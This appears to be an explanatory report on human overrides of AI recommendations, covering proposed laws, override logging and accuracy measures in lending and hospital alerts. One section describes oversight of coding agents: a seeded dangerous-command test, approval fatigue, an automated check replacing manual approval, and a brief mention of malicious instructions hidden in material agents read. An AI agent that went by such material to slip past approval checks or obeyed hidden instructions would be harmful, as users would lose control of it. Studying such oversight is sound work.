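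Under the bill, the Labor Department could fine employers up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times as much for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and a court could award up to three times their actual damages. The court could also add $5,000 to $20,000 each time an employer punished someone for an override, and $10,000 to $100,000 each time an employer retaliated against someone for complaining or for using another right under the bill. Employers could not use an arbitration clause in an employment contract to keep these claims out of court.

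An employer's options are less clear when a professional's overrides are often wrong. The right to override depends on the professional's judgement at the time, so a sincere but mistaken override would usually be protected. A hospital could probably still discipline a doctor who rejected recommendations without looking at the patient's records, because she would not have exercised judgement. It would be harder to deal with a doctor who reads every record carefully and still makes more harmful overrides than her colleagues.

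The bill would also restrict "override data", meaning any data about whether people followed the AI. An employer's policy would have to ban sharing this data when it covers a named professional or a group so small that someone could work out who is in it. A hospital could publish an override rate for 300 nurses, but probably not for the two who work nights on one ward. It could still study how well the AI performs.

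The rule covers sharing data but not collecting it, and the bill does not define sharing. It is unclear whether a court would count an analyst sending a nurse's override record to her manager as sharing. If it did, it would be difficult for the manager to punish the nurse for disagreeing, but also difficult for anyone to notice if most of her overrides were wrong.

The bill makes an exception for legal cases about malpractice, negligence or other violations of the law. A patient's lawyer could therefore still use the record that makes radiologists nervous, and the bill does not protect them against a malpractice claim over an override. The exception might also help the defence, because a radiologist whose overrides were right 48 times out of 50 would want the jury to know it.

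The U.S. Senate bill bans adverse employment action only against people who override the AI. A hospital that punished a nurse for following a wrong recommendation would not violate it.

### California's attempt to protect both choices

Assembly Bill 2575 would have protected health workers who followed an AI as well as those who overrode it. Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that nurses were in a "double bind", risking blame if they followed a machine that was wrong and retaliation if they overrode it. The California Nurses Association, which sponsored the bill with the state's labour federation, also argued that nurses have a professional duty to speak up when they think something will harm a patient.

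The bill applied to workers who care directly for patients, so it would not have helped an insurer's medical directors. It would have barred employers from retaliating against these workers "based solely on" their override of an AI's output or their reliance on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any that required them to defer to the AI. Someone who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief and issued citations.

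Hospitals objected that this would protect bad decisions. David Simon of the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that, as the association read it, a hospital could not take remedial action against a clinician whose override harmed a patient. That reading is hard to reconcile with the final text. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who overrode an alert without examining the patient, because she would have failed to meet the standard of care whether or not an AI was involved.

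The opponents included the California Medical Association, which represents many of the doctors the bill would have protected. But much of the opponents' case concerned an earlier version that also required hospitals to disclose detailed information about their AI systems. According to the California Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the April version, the University of California expected compliance to cost it about $30 million a year, mostly to track information from software suppliers. Legislators amended the bill nine times and removed the disclosure duties before passing it on 31 August. The final Assembly vote was 51 to 16.

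Newsom vetoed it a month later. According to Holland & Knight, he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The physician Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that he did not discuss the clause on failure to override in his veto message. We therefore don't know whether he would have signed that clause by itself.

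The word "solely" makes the protection weak. Employers rarely dismiss someone for just one reason. If a hospital could show that a nurse's lateness had played any real part in its decision, it could argue that it had not acted solely because of her overrides. Amber Lynch, the former naviHealth coordinator, had missed her targets and filed paperwork late. Someone with a similar record would have had trouble winning under this test, even if her employer had never fired anyone else for late paperwork.

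The objection to the Labor Commissioner's role is partly right. Under the bill, the commissioner would not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and the commissioner's decision would not settle any malpractice case. But suppose a nurse overrides an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the patient dies. The hospital fires her, saying she failed to examine the patient properly. To decide whether this was the real reason or an excuse, the commissioner would need some idea of what a proper examination involves.

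A new version could replace "solely" with something closer to the federal bill's test, so that an employer couldn't avoid liability by finding a second reason. The medical question would remain, because the hospital would still defend itself by criticising the nurse's work. The commissioner could ask an independent clinician for advice on it, which seems more proportionate than having no protection at all.

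Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. Bihorac argues that the law doesn't settle what happens when a clinician uses that judgement to resist a system her hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that the unions were happier with the session as a whole, having won seven of the nine AI bills they wanted. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the labour federation, said there was still work to do on AI in health care. Newsom praised the aims of AB 2575 and urged legislators to return to the subject, but he leaves office in January 2027, so any new bill will go to his successor.

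## Recording overrides and measuring whether they were right

A hospital and a nurse who disagree about whether her overrides were sound can't settle the question without a record of what the AI recommended, what she decided and what happened to the patients. The record also has to cover the recommendations that she and her colleagues followed, because her overrides may look bad until someone counts the AI errors that her colleagues accepted.

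### What the log should hold

A useful log has one entry for every recommendation. For the loan application with the debt listed twice, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why the employer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Refuse, 62 percent risk of default | Shows what the reviewer was responding to |
| Model version | 4.2 | A new version makes different mistakes |
| Final decision | Approve | Shows whether she overrode |
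| Time | Opened 10.02, decided 10.09 | Reveals decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file |
| Direction | From refusal to approval | Wrong approvals and wrong refusals do different harm |
| Reason | Same debt listed twice | Points to faults in the model or its data |
| Later outcome | Repaid in full | Helps to show who was right |

The log should store the recommendation exactly as the reviewer saw it. Researchers could study the wrong scores in Allegheny County only because they knew which scores the call workers had seen. The time between opening a file and deciding can't confirm that the reviewer read it. Eight seconds is too short to read a long file, but a reviewer who takes seven minutes may have read it or been on the phone.

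Reviewers can also disagree with a model by changing what goes into it. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces European banking guidelines that treat overrides of a model's inputs separately from overrides of its outputs. Suppose the loan officer deletes the duplicate debt and reruns the model. It now recommends approval, and she accepts. If the log keeps only the latest recommendation, this will be counted as agreement, so the log should also keep the first recommendation and the correction.

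Recording overrides in detail but agreements as a single click hides the wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted. It also penalizes overriding, because when a case goes badly, an investigator will find a name, a time and a written reason for anyone who disagreed, and almost nothing about anyone who agreed. Software can store most of the fields automatically for both overrides and agreements, and reviewers can add reasons for a random sample of agreements.

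### Four measures

Once the log covers every case, an employer can look for patterns. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks and then changes the model, the task or the way people work.

The easiest number to calculate is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers override. It doesn't depend on who was right. Three other measures do:

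- Override precision is the share of overrides in which the recommendation was in fact wrong.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override.
- The false override rate is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. Reviewers override a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones, so

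override rate = *e*·*c* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer and overriding a right one always gives the wrong answer. Compared with accepting everything, reviewers therefore change the share of correct decisions by

*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*.

Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each team overrides 100.

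| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 20 | 90 |
| Errors left at the end | 40 | 180 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Override precision | 80% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False override rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Change in accuracy | +6 points | −8 points |

Team A's 40 remaining errors are the 20 it missed and the 20 it introduced. Team B ends up with 180 errors, but would have had 100 if it had accepted every recommendation. It overrides right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so it would do equally well by choosing 100 cases at random.

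A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the teams apart. If she tells both to halve their overrides, and each drops half at random, team B's errors fall from 180 to 140, but team A's rise from 40 to 70.

Precision is not enough by itself either. If a team overrides only five of 100 wrong recommendations and no correct ones, its precision is 100 percent, but its catch rate is 5 percent and 95 errors remain.

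Precision also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a new version makes only 20 errors in 1,000, and team A's catch rate and false override rate stay the same. The team now corrects 16 errors and wrongly overrides about 22 correct answers. Its precision falls from 80 to about 42 percent, and its overrides do slightly more harm than good, even though the team is no worse at spotting errors. Real reviewers might override less as they came to trust the new version, but only if they knew it had improved.

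The accuracy formula treats all errors as equally bad. If some are worse, such as those that could leave a child in danger, the employer should calculate the measures separately for each direction and weight the errors by the harm they do. The formula also assumes only two options. When there are more, a person can catch an error without correcting it, as when a doctor rejects a wrong dose but chooses another wrong one.

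### Override rates for coding agents

Some of the largest published figures on disagreement with AI concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. When Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission to run a command, the user can approve or reject the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 3 percent of these requests but 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval.

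Neither percentage measures how well users oversee the agent. Most commands are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Users might also reject a good plan because they have changed their minds. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3 percent of the harmless ones. Their overall rejection rate would be about 3.0 percent if they missed every dangerous command and 3.1 percent if they caught every one. Figures on how often doctors override medication alerts have the same limitation.

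A seeded case has a known right answer and tests whether reviewers notice a wrong recommendation. Anthropic used one to measure the catch rate among 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study and not told what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

About 17 percent of testers refused the command early in a session, compared with about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. That could explain the drop, but people who never read the requests would also reach 50 sooner, which could lower the later refusal rate.

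An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check as the default. It reports no false override rate for the testers, which matters because someone who refuses every command will catch all the dangerous ones. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its agents now resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

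Interruptions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 percent of its turns, compared with around 9 percent for more experienced users. The more experienced users also let it run without any manual approval in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

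That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many faulty turns users let continue. Many interruptions had nothing to do with a wrong answer. Anthropic had its own model classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32 percent, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone.

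Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Users should need to intervene less as an agent improves, but without data on the success rate, the same fall could have meant that staff had stopped checking the agent's work.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

In ordinary work, nobody knows the right answers in advance. An employer can wait for outcomes, study appeals or have someone judge a sample of cases again, but each method can give misleading results.

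Lenders see outcomes only for the loans they make, and courts only for the defendants they release. This problem of selective outcomes limits what seems the most objective way to judge overrides. A lender learns whether the model was wrong to recommend refusing a loan only if the officer overrides it, and whether it was wrong to recommend approval only if she agrees.

Suppose the model recommends refusing 300 applicants. The officer approves 40 of them, of whom 30 repay and 10 default, so the precision of these overrides is 75 percent. Her catch rate, the share of the model's wrong refusals that she overrode, depends on how many of the 260 people she refused would have repaid. It is 100 percent if none would have and about 10 percent (30 of 290) if all would have. The lender cannot tell from repayment records where in that range she falls.

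In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem for bail decisions in a large American city. The court assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar people but released different shares of them.

For example, suppose one judge releases 70 percent of defendants with low risk scores, and 10 percent of those she releases miss court or get arrested again. The rate is 12 percent for a judge who releases 80 percent and 14 percent for one who releases 90 percent. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 percent, an estimate of the rate for the whole group, including the people judges detained.

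The economists repeated the calculation for many cut-off scores. For each judge, they could then estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as she did. Without that adjustment, a strict judge might seem skilled just because she released few people.

The estimate depends on extending the line correctly beyond the data. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several methods, including one that stopped at the most lenient judge and calculated upper and lower limits for the remaining defendants. An employer can use this approach only if it assigns cases more or less at random. If the best loan officer gets the hardest files, differences between officers partly reflect their applicants. A lender could instead approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accept the losses, but a court could not reasonably release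 dangerous defendants to test a model.

Even a visible outcome may not show whether a decision was right. Approving a loan to a borrower with a 5 percent risk of default was sensible even if she later loses her job and stops paying. The decision can also change the outcome. If a caseworker overrides a low risk score and visits a family, and the child comes to no harm, the visit may have been unnecessary or may have prevented harm.

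Appeals usually bring an answer sooner, but they come only from people who know about a decision, dislike it and have the energy to fight it. People who were wrongly given a loan, for example, don't appeal. A high success rate among the few decisions that people challenge is therefore weak evidence about the rest, as with the refusals in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. An appeal may also succeed because of a document that neither the model nor the reviewer had, so the reviewer could not have known the decision was wrong.

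A second review can cover the cases that outcomes and appeals miss. A second reviewer judges a sampled case without knowing the first reviewer's decision. She should not see the AI's recommendation either, at least until she has given her own answer, because it could influence her as it may have influenced the first reviewer.

The sample has to include agreements as well as overrides, and the employer has to weight the results to reflect the share of each group it sampled. Suppose reviewers override 1,000 recommendations and accept 9,000, and the employer randomly picks 200 cases of each kind for second review. The second reviewers judge the recommendation wrong in 120 of the overrides and 10 of the agreements. Each sampled override represents five overrides, and each sampled agreement represents 45 agreements, so the original reviewers caught about 600 wrong recommendations and missed about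 450, a catch rate of 57 percent. If the employer pooled the samples without weighting them, it would get 120 out of 130, or 92 percent.

Even that figure is rough. With only 10 errors found among 200 agreements, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 percent, which would put the catch rate between roughly 43 and 70 percent. The employer could narrow this range much more by reviewing additional agreements than by reviewing additional overrides.

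Second reviewers make mistakes too, which is a serious problem when wrong recommendations are rare. If they are wrong in 5 percent of cases, they will reject about 10 of the 200 agreements even if every recommendation was right. Having a third person check the cases where the first two reviewers disagree removes many of these false alarms, but it cannot reveal an error that both missed.

The second reviewer may also know less than the first did. A hotline worker might have overridden a score because of something in the caller's voice that she never wrote down. Showing the second reviewer the written reason for an override would help, but it would also reveal the first decision. The first reviewer could instead add new facts, such as the applicant's better-paid job, to the case file and keep the reasons for the decision in the log, which the second reviewer wouldn't see. Even then, a second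 review of a refused loan can show that another officer would have approved it, but not that the applicant would have repaid.

### How lenders track overrides

Lenders already do much of this routinely. OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021) is a booklet for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. It distinguishes low-side overrides, which approve applicants whose credit scores are below the bank's cut-off, from high-side overrides, which refuse applicants whose scores meet it. Banks typically track how overrides perform by reason code, score band, sales channel and the analyst who approved the credit.

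To judge low-side overrides, which are loans approved despite a score below the cut-off, the OCC recommends comparing them with the loans just above the cut-off. In theory, the overrides just below the cut-off should do better, presumably because an analyst had a specific reason to approve each one. The comparison takes months because a loan usually counts as "bad" only when it is more than 60 or 90 days overdue.

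In the booklet's table of sample figures, the cut-off seems to be 650. Analysts approved 60 applicants who scored between 625 and 649, and 8 percent of those loans went bad, compared with 5 percent in the band just above the cut-off. The overrides therefore fail the test, but only about five of the 60 loans went bad, and a 5 percent rate would have meant three. A bank would want far more cases before blaming the analysts.

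The sample figures also include 110 high-side overrides. The bank cannot calculate how many of those accounts would have gone bad, because it never gave the applicants a card. This is a serious gap, since the OCC warns that excessive overrides may be a sign of illegal discrimination. If an analyst wrongly refuses qualified applicants from one ethnic group, her refusals produce no bad loans, so a bank would need to review them a second time or compare refusal rates for similar applicants to detect the problem.

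Banks generally also set limits on overrides in each direction. A limit can usefully prompt an investigation when overrides rise unexpectedly, but a hard cap would restrict team A as much as team B.

The booklet remains current, although in April 2026 OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded two older documents that it refers to, the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and its 2011 guidance on model risk. Three regulators jointly issued the replacement, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They advise banks to compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, keep monitoring it and listen to the people who use it, but they set no specific rule on overrides. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI or AI agents. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for failing to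 follow it.

Under Article 172(3) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as reproduced by the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, banks that use their own models to assign borrowers to risk grades must document each override and who was responsible for it. They must also analyse how loans with overridden grades perform, including those whose grades a particular person overrode. A fair comparison between people has to allow for differences in their cases.

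Under EU guidelines quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement*, banks should also compare the model's performance before and after people override its outputs. For a yes-or-no decision, that comparison would give the change in accuracy, *e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*f*. If overrides have made the results significantly worse, the bank should make sure that staff use them correctly. The guidelines separately call for banks to improve the model when there are many overrides. A bank that did this without first checking whether the overrides were right could change a good model to suit team B.

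## What overrides reveal about the model

When reviewers keep overriding the same kind of recommendation, the model may have a fault that its developers can fix. But reviewers also override good recommendations and accept bad ones, so an employer needs to find out why they disagreed before changing the model.

### From a cluster of overrides to a cause

Suppose a lender's officers usually override 5 percent of recommendations, and this month they overrode 60 out of 1,000. The total is close to the usual rate, but an analyst who splits the cases by type of applicant finds that 24 of the overrides involved self-employed people, who made up only 80 of the cases. At the usual rate, officers would have overridden about four of those 80.

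She then splits those 24 by branch, model version and written reason. They come from every branch, so one stubborn officer is an unlikely explanation. Nearly all of them followed the switch to version 4.2, and most of the reasons mention income. Finally, she reads the files, including those of self-employed applicants whose recommendations the officers accepted, because the same fault may have gone unnoticed there. She might find any of these causes:

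| Cause | What the files show | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The model has the right facts but overestimates how many of these applicants default | Retrain the model |
| Bad threshold | The predictions are accurate, but the lender refuses people at a level of risk it could accept | Move the cut-off |
| Missing data | The model treats an empty payslip field as no income | Correct the input |
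| Wrong person or time | Officers see the recommendation before the applicant's accounts arrive | Send it later or to someone else |

Some clusters appear by chance. If the analyst checks 40 groups and each has a 1 in 20 chance of looking unusual even if nothing is wrong, she can expect about two false leads. She should therefore check whether the pattern continues next month.

It can also be hard to tell a wrong prediction from a bad threshold. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20 percent. Officers approve some applicants the model scored at 22 percent, and only 10 percent of those approved default. The model may have overestimated the risk, or the officers may have picked the safest people in the group. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of applicants with that score.

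### How often doctors override alerts

Hospitals have studied overrides in the most detail. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may alert her that it interacts with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. She can change the prescription or override the alert. Many of these alerts use fixed rules, such as flagging two particular drugs whenever they appear together, and not a learned model. Other employers can therefore learn more from why doctors override the alerts than from how often they do.

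A 2006 review, reprinted in van der Sijs (2009), *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts were overridden. It covered all kinds of alerts, including those for allergies, overdoses and duplicate orders. Ye and Bronstein (2025), in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, credit the range to another team and report it as the rate at which doctors override drug-interaction alerts. The 49 percent matches the lowest figure for alerts about definite allergies at a Boston hospital, where the rate reached 73 percent within five years. The 96 percent is for medium-severity interactions in primary care.

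The studies in the review found override rates from 35 to 96 percent for drug interaction alerts alone, though the lowest figure may be misleading because that study counted some interactions in a separate category. In one study, doctors overrode only 27 percent of serious overdose alerts.

More recent override rates also vary. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that doctors overrode about 60 percent of 24,849 alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings. The rate depends heavily on which alerts a hospital or practice decides to show.

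### Screening 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for faulty alerts across the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. The software generated about 51 million alert events between January and June 2023, but 93 percent were passive or never appeared on screen. The team focused on about 1,500 different alerts that interrupt staff, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of these alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

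The team first ranked the alerts by how often they fired without anyone acting on them, and looked for sudden changes. It then split the results by hospital, staff role and department. Finally, it showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, and asked why each alert existed and why people overrode it.

Eight of the 11 alerts had been firing at a steady rate. One of these was meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, but they took no action on 98 percent of its 141,431 warnings. The panel found that it fired for diagnoses such as depression on a patient's general problem list, even if she was in hospital for something else. It also gave nurses no way to act from within the alert. Another prompted doctors to check a patient's home medicines, but it could interrupt them before the pharmacist had finished her part of the job. About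 half of all interruptions came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, so the hospital may have to keep some of them however often staff dismiss them.

The other three alerts had risen sharply. The team investigated one, which warned that an infected patient was not under the right isolation precautions. It surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10 percent of overrides. Technical staff found no errors or recent changes in its logic.

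Interviews turned up a different explanation. Around the time of the surge, Mayo had stopped requiring masks except around high-risk patients. It had designed the alert to help infection control administrators monitor patients, but had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors too. At the site with the surge, many nurses were new, the patients were more complex than elsewhere, and nurses thought monitoring isolation rules was outside their job.

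The sudden increase at one site was the useful clue that this alert needed attention. The override rate would not have shown this, because the three rising alerts averaged 95.3 percent and the eight steady ones 95.0 percent.

Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert silently to infection control administrators only. They say the improvements were implemented but give no figures for overrides or patient outcomes afterwards. Ranking alerts by number of overrides draws attention to those that fire most often, so a hospital using this method could miss a rare alert that is wrong every time.

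### A kidney-disease alert that helped despite the overrides

An override log is more useful if reviewers say what they plan to do instead. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure. They used data from a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics, in which only one of two groups of doctors saw the alert.

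The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart. It recommended starting a blood pressure drug or raising the dose, with orders for the drug and a blood test already ticked. The doctor could not continue until she accepted the alert, deferred it to the next visit or gave a reason for overriding it. The alert appeared 1,243 times for a group of 1,029 patients. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6 percent) and deferred it 182 times.

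In 650 of the 742 overrides (88 percent), the doctor said she would first repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Most of these doctors were postponing the decision, which doesn't mean they thought the recommendation was wrong.

Doctors also left 98 written comments, which point to several problems. Some patients had reacted badly to the recommended drug before, or had normal readings at home, which suggests the alert lacked relevant data. One doctor wrote that the patient did not have kidney disease. Others said they were not the patient's usual doctor or that a specialist was managing the condition. One had never met the patient and found the alert "too early", and another asked the clinic to remove an alert that stopped her from starting a visit.

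Accepting the alert was not a reliable sign of agreement either. Doctors who accepted it still had to sign the orders, and they signed only 33 to 39 percent of orders to start one of the two main types of drug and 12 to 14 percent of orders to increase a dose. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake. One patient noticed a drug on her list that she had never taken, and her doctor attributed this to a misunderstanding.

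Yet in the trial, patients' blood pressure fell significantly more in the alert group, and doctors took a recommended action for 49.9 percent of those patients, compared with 34.6 percent in the other group. Doctors may have overridden the alert and then ordered the drug later in the visit. If the clinics had judged the alert by its override rate, they might have switched it off even though it was helping patients.

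Samal and colleagues did not test a corrected version. They concluded that interrupting doctors as they opened the chart was a major design problem, and that advice about consulting a kidney specialist might work better as a separate alert. They also noted that doctors could defer the alert without giving a reason, so some may have deferred it just to get past it.

### Why an override is not proof of a model error

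Doctors can override far more alerts than are false. In one study from a review of override rates, they overrode 68 percent of alerts, and in another, 94 percent, but fewer than two in five alerts were false alarms in either study. The review's override rates ranged from 49 to 96 percent, and *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) assumes they are close to the share of false alerts when it compares its own system with older ones.

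A doctor can have a good reason to override a correct alert. Two drugs may interact, but she may have no better treatment and plan to monitor the patient with blood tests. The warning is accurate, even though changing the prescription would be the wrong decision. Before a hospital counts errors, it needs to decide whether it is judging the warning or the action it implies.

Doctors also override alerts they should have followed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and found 68 percent appropriate. Many of the other 158 put patients at risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. If a developer labelled all 496 as model errors, at least those 158 labels would be wrong.

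Bad overrides can be concentrated among the few alerts that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3 percent of the alerts it reviewed were clinically appropriate, and that doctors responded inappropriately to just 6 percent of all alerts. But almost two-thirds of those inappropriate responses were to appropriate alerts. By these figures, doctors responded inappropriately to roughly half of the appropriate alerts.

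Grouping overrides can show where doctors disagree with recommendations, but not who is right. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them process some common painkillers slowly. Doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts when the patient had an earlier prescription for this type of drug, and 4 percent when the patient had none. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug safely could continue. But long-term use at high doses can cause serious side effects such as bleeding, so some of those patients may have needed the warning most.

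The reasons people record for overrides do not reliably show whether the model was wrong if people choose them carelessly. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9 percent. The most common reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", accounted for 43 percent of overrides. Clinicians cited incorrect allergy information in fewer than 1 percent. Doctors told the researchers that they expected false alarms and often picked a meaningless reason, such as the default.

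In 70 percent of these alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52 percent the patient had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress 52 to 70 percent of the alerts. They acknowledge that clinicians may override almost everything out of habit. The override rate was still 98.5 percent when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, so an override at this hospital is very weak evidence about any particular alert. A record that a patient received the drug also does not prove that the patient tolerated it.

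Even specialists disagree about which alerts a hospital can safely remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked 18 doctors and six pharmacists about the 24 interaction alerts that staff at a Dutch hospital overrode most often. No more than 13 of the 24 respondents agreed that the hospital could safely turn off any one alert. Drug knowledge and routine monitoring varied between departments, so an alert that was unnecessary in one could still protect patients in another.

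When doctors often override an alert, it can be better to check for missing data first. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions, of which doctors overrode 88 percent. It traced false alarms partly to missing patient information, such as QTc, a heart measurement that helps show whether a drug combination is dangerous. Another cause was too broad a "screening interval", presumably the period within which the software treats two prescriptions as overlapping. A hospital could fix both problems without hiding the warning for patients who need it.

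### Models that learn what clinicians dismiss

Some researchers want to reduce the number of alerts by training a model on past overrides. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, used 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. They trained several models to predict whether a doctor would accept or reject an alert. The best model was right in 85 to 89 percent of cases. The researchers proposed that the hospital hide alerts the doctor would probably reject, or show them without interrupting her, and email her a weekly report of all alerts.

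This accuracy measures how well the model predicts which alerts doctors will dismiss, and some of those dismissals may be mistakes. The inputs also included the doctor's identity and department. Suppose a doctor rejects 98 of every 100 alerts without reading them, and five of the 100 warn of a real danger. A model that predicts she will reject every alert is 98 percent accurate. If the hospital uses those predictions to hide alerts, she won't see any of the five dangerous ones, and a patient may already have taken the drug by the time she gets the weekly email.

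Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) used a similar prediction model more cautiously. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* explains that hospitals could avoid some pointless alerts by adding simple conditions, such as not recommending cholesterol screening for hospice patients. The researchers used their model to suggest conditions that people could read and check. They analysed 1,727 suggestions, according to VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024). Of these, 76 matched changes staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 changes would have removed 9.3 percent of nearly 3 million alerts.

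Only about 6 percent of the suggestions had this kind of support. The others may still have been right, but a hospital that applied every suggestion automatically would have made more than 1,600 changes without similar evidence. It is much safer to use clinicians' dismissals to find possible changes for people to check than to hide things automatically because clinicians dismissed them.

Experts can also choose alerts by their medical relevance. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites an intensive care study in which hospitals kept only the interaction alerts judged relevant to that setting, and the number of high-risk drug combinations fell by 12 percent. The evidence for using AI to refine alerts is weaker. The paper's own review found ten studies. Only two had put the alerts into hospital practice, and none had tested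 its model on outside data.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to train a reward model, which scores recommendations by how much people seem to prefer them. Its example is a clinician who looks after 200 patients with heart failure and receives new recommendations every day. The patients' results become visible over weeks or months, so developers could check whether the clinician's preferences led to better care. Without that check, the reward model could learn her bad habits along with her medical judgement.

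### How penalties hide the model's errors

Alert fatigue can make a model look worse than it is, because people dismiss good advice along with bad. Penalizing overrides can make it look better, because reviewers let errors stand. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers correct 80 of the errors. If fear of punishment cuts that number to 30, a manager who counts only corrected errors would think the error rate had fallen from 8 percent to 3 percent, when it is still 10 percent.

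Overrides can reveal fewer errors even as the model gets worse. If the model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and employees catch 80 percent of those errors, correct overrides reveal errors in 8 percent of cases. If the error rate doubled to 20 percent and the catch rate fell to 30 percent, they would reveal errors in only 6 percent of cases.

A penalty can also mislead developers about what to fix. Suppose the loan model's 100 errors are 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong approvals, and officers correct 40 of each when there is no penalty. If a penalty mainly deters officers from approving loans against the model's advice, they might correct only five wrong refusals but still correct 40 wrong approvals. Developers would then see eight wrong approvals for every wrong refusal and might make the model stricter, even though it makes both errors equally often.

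Comparisons between workplaces have the same problem. If a branch manager criticises every override, officers at that branch will report fewer of the model's mistakes. The lender might then conclude that the model works especially well there, or that the officers there are better at using it.

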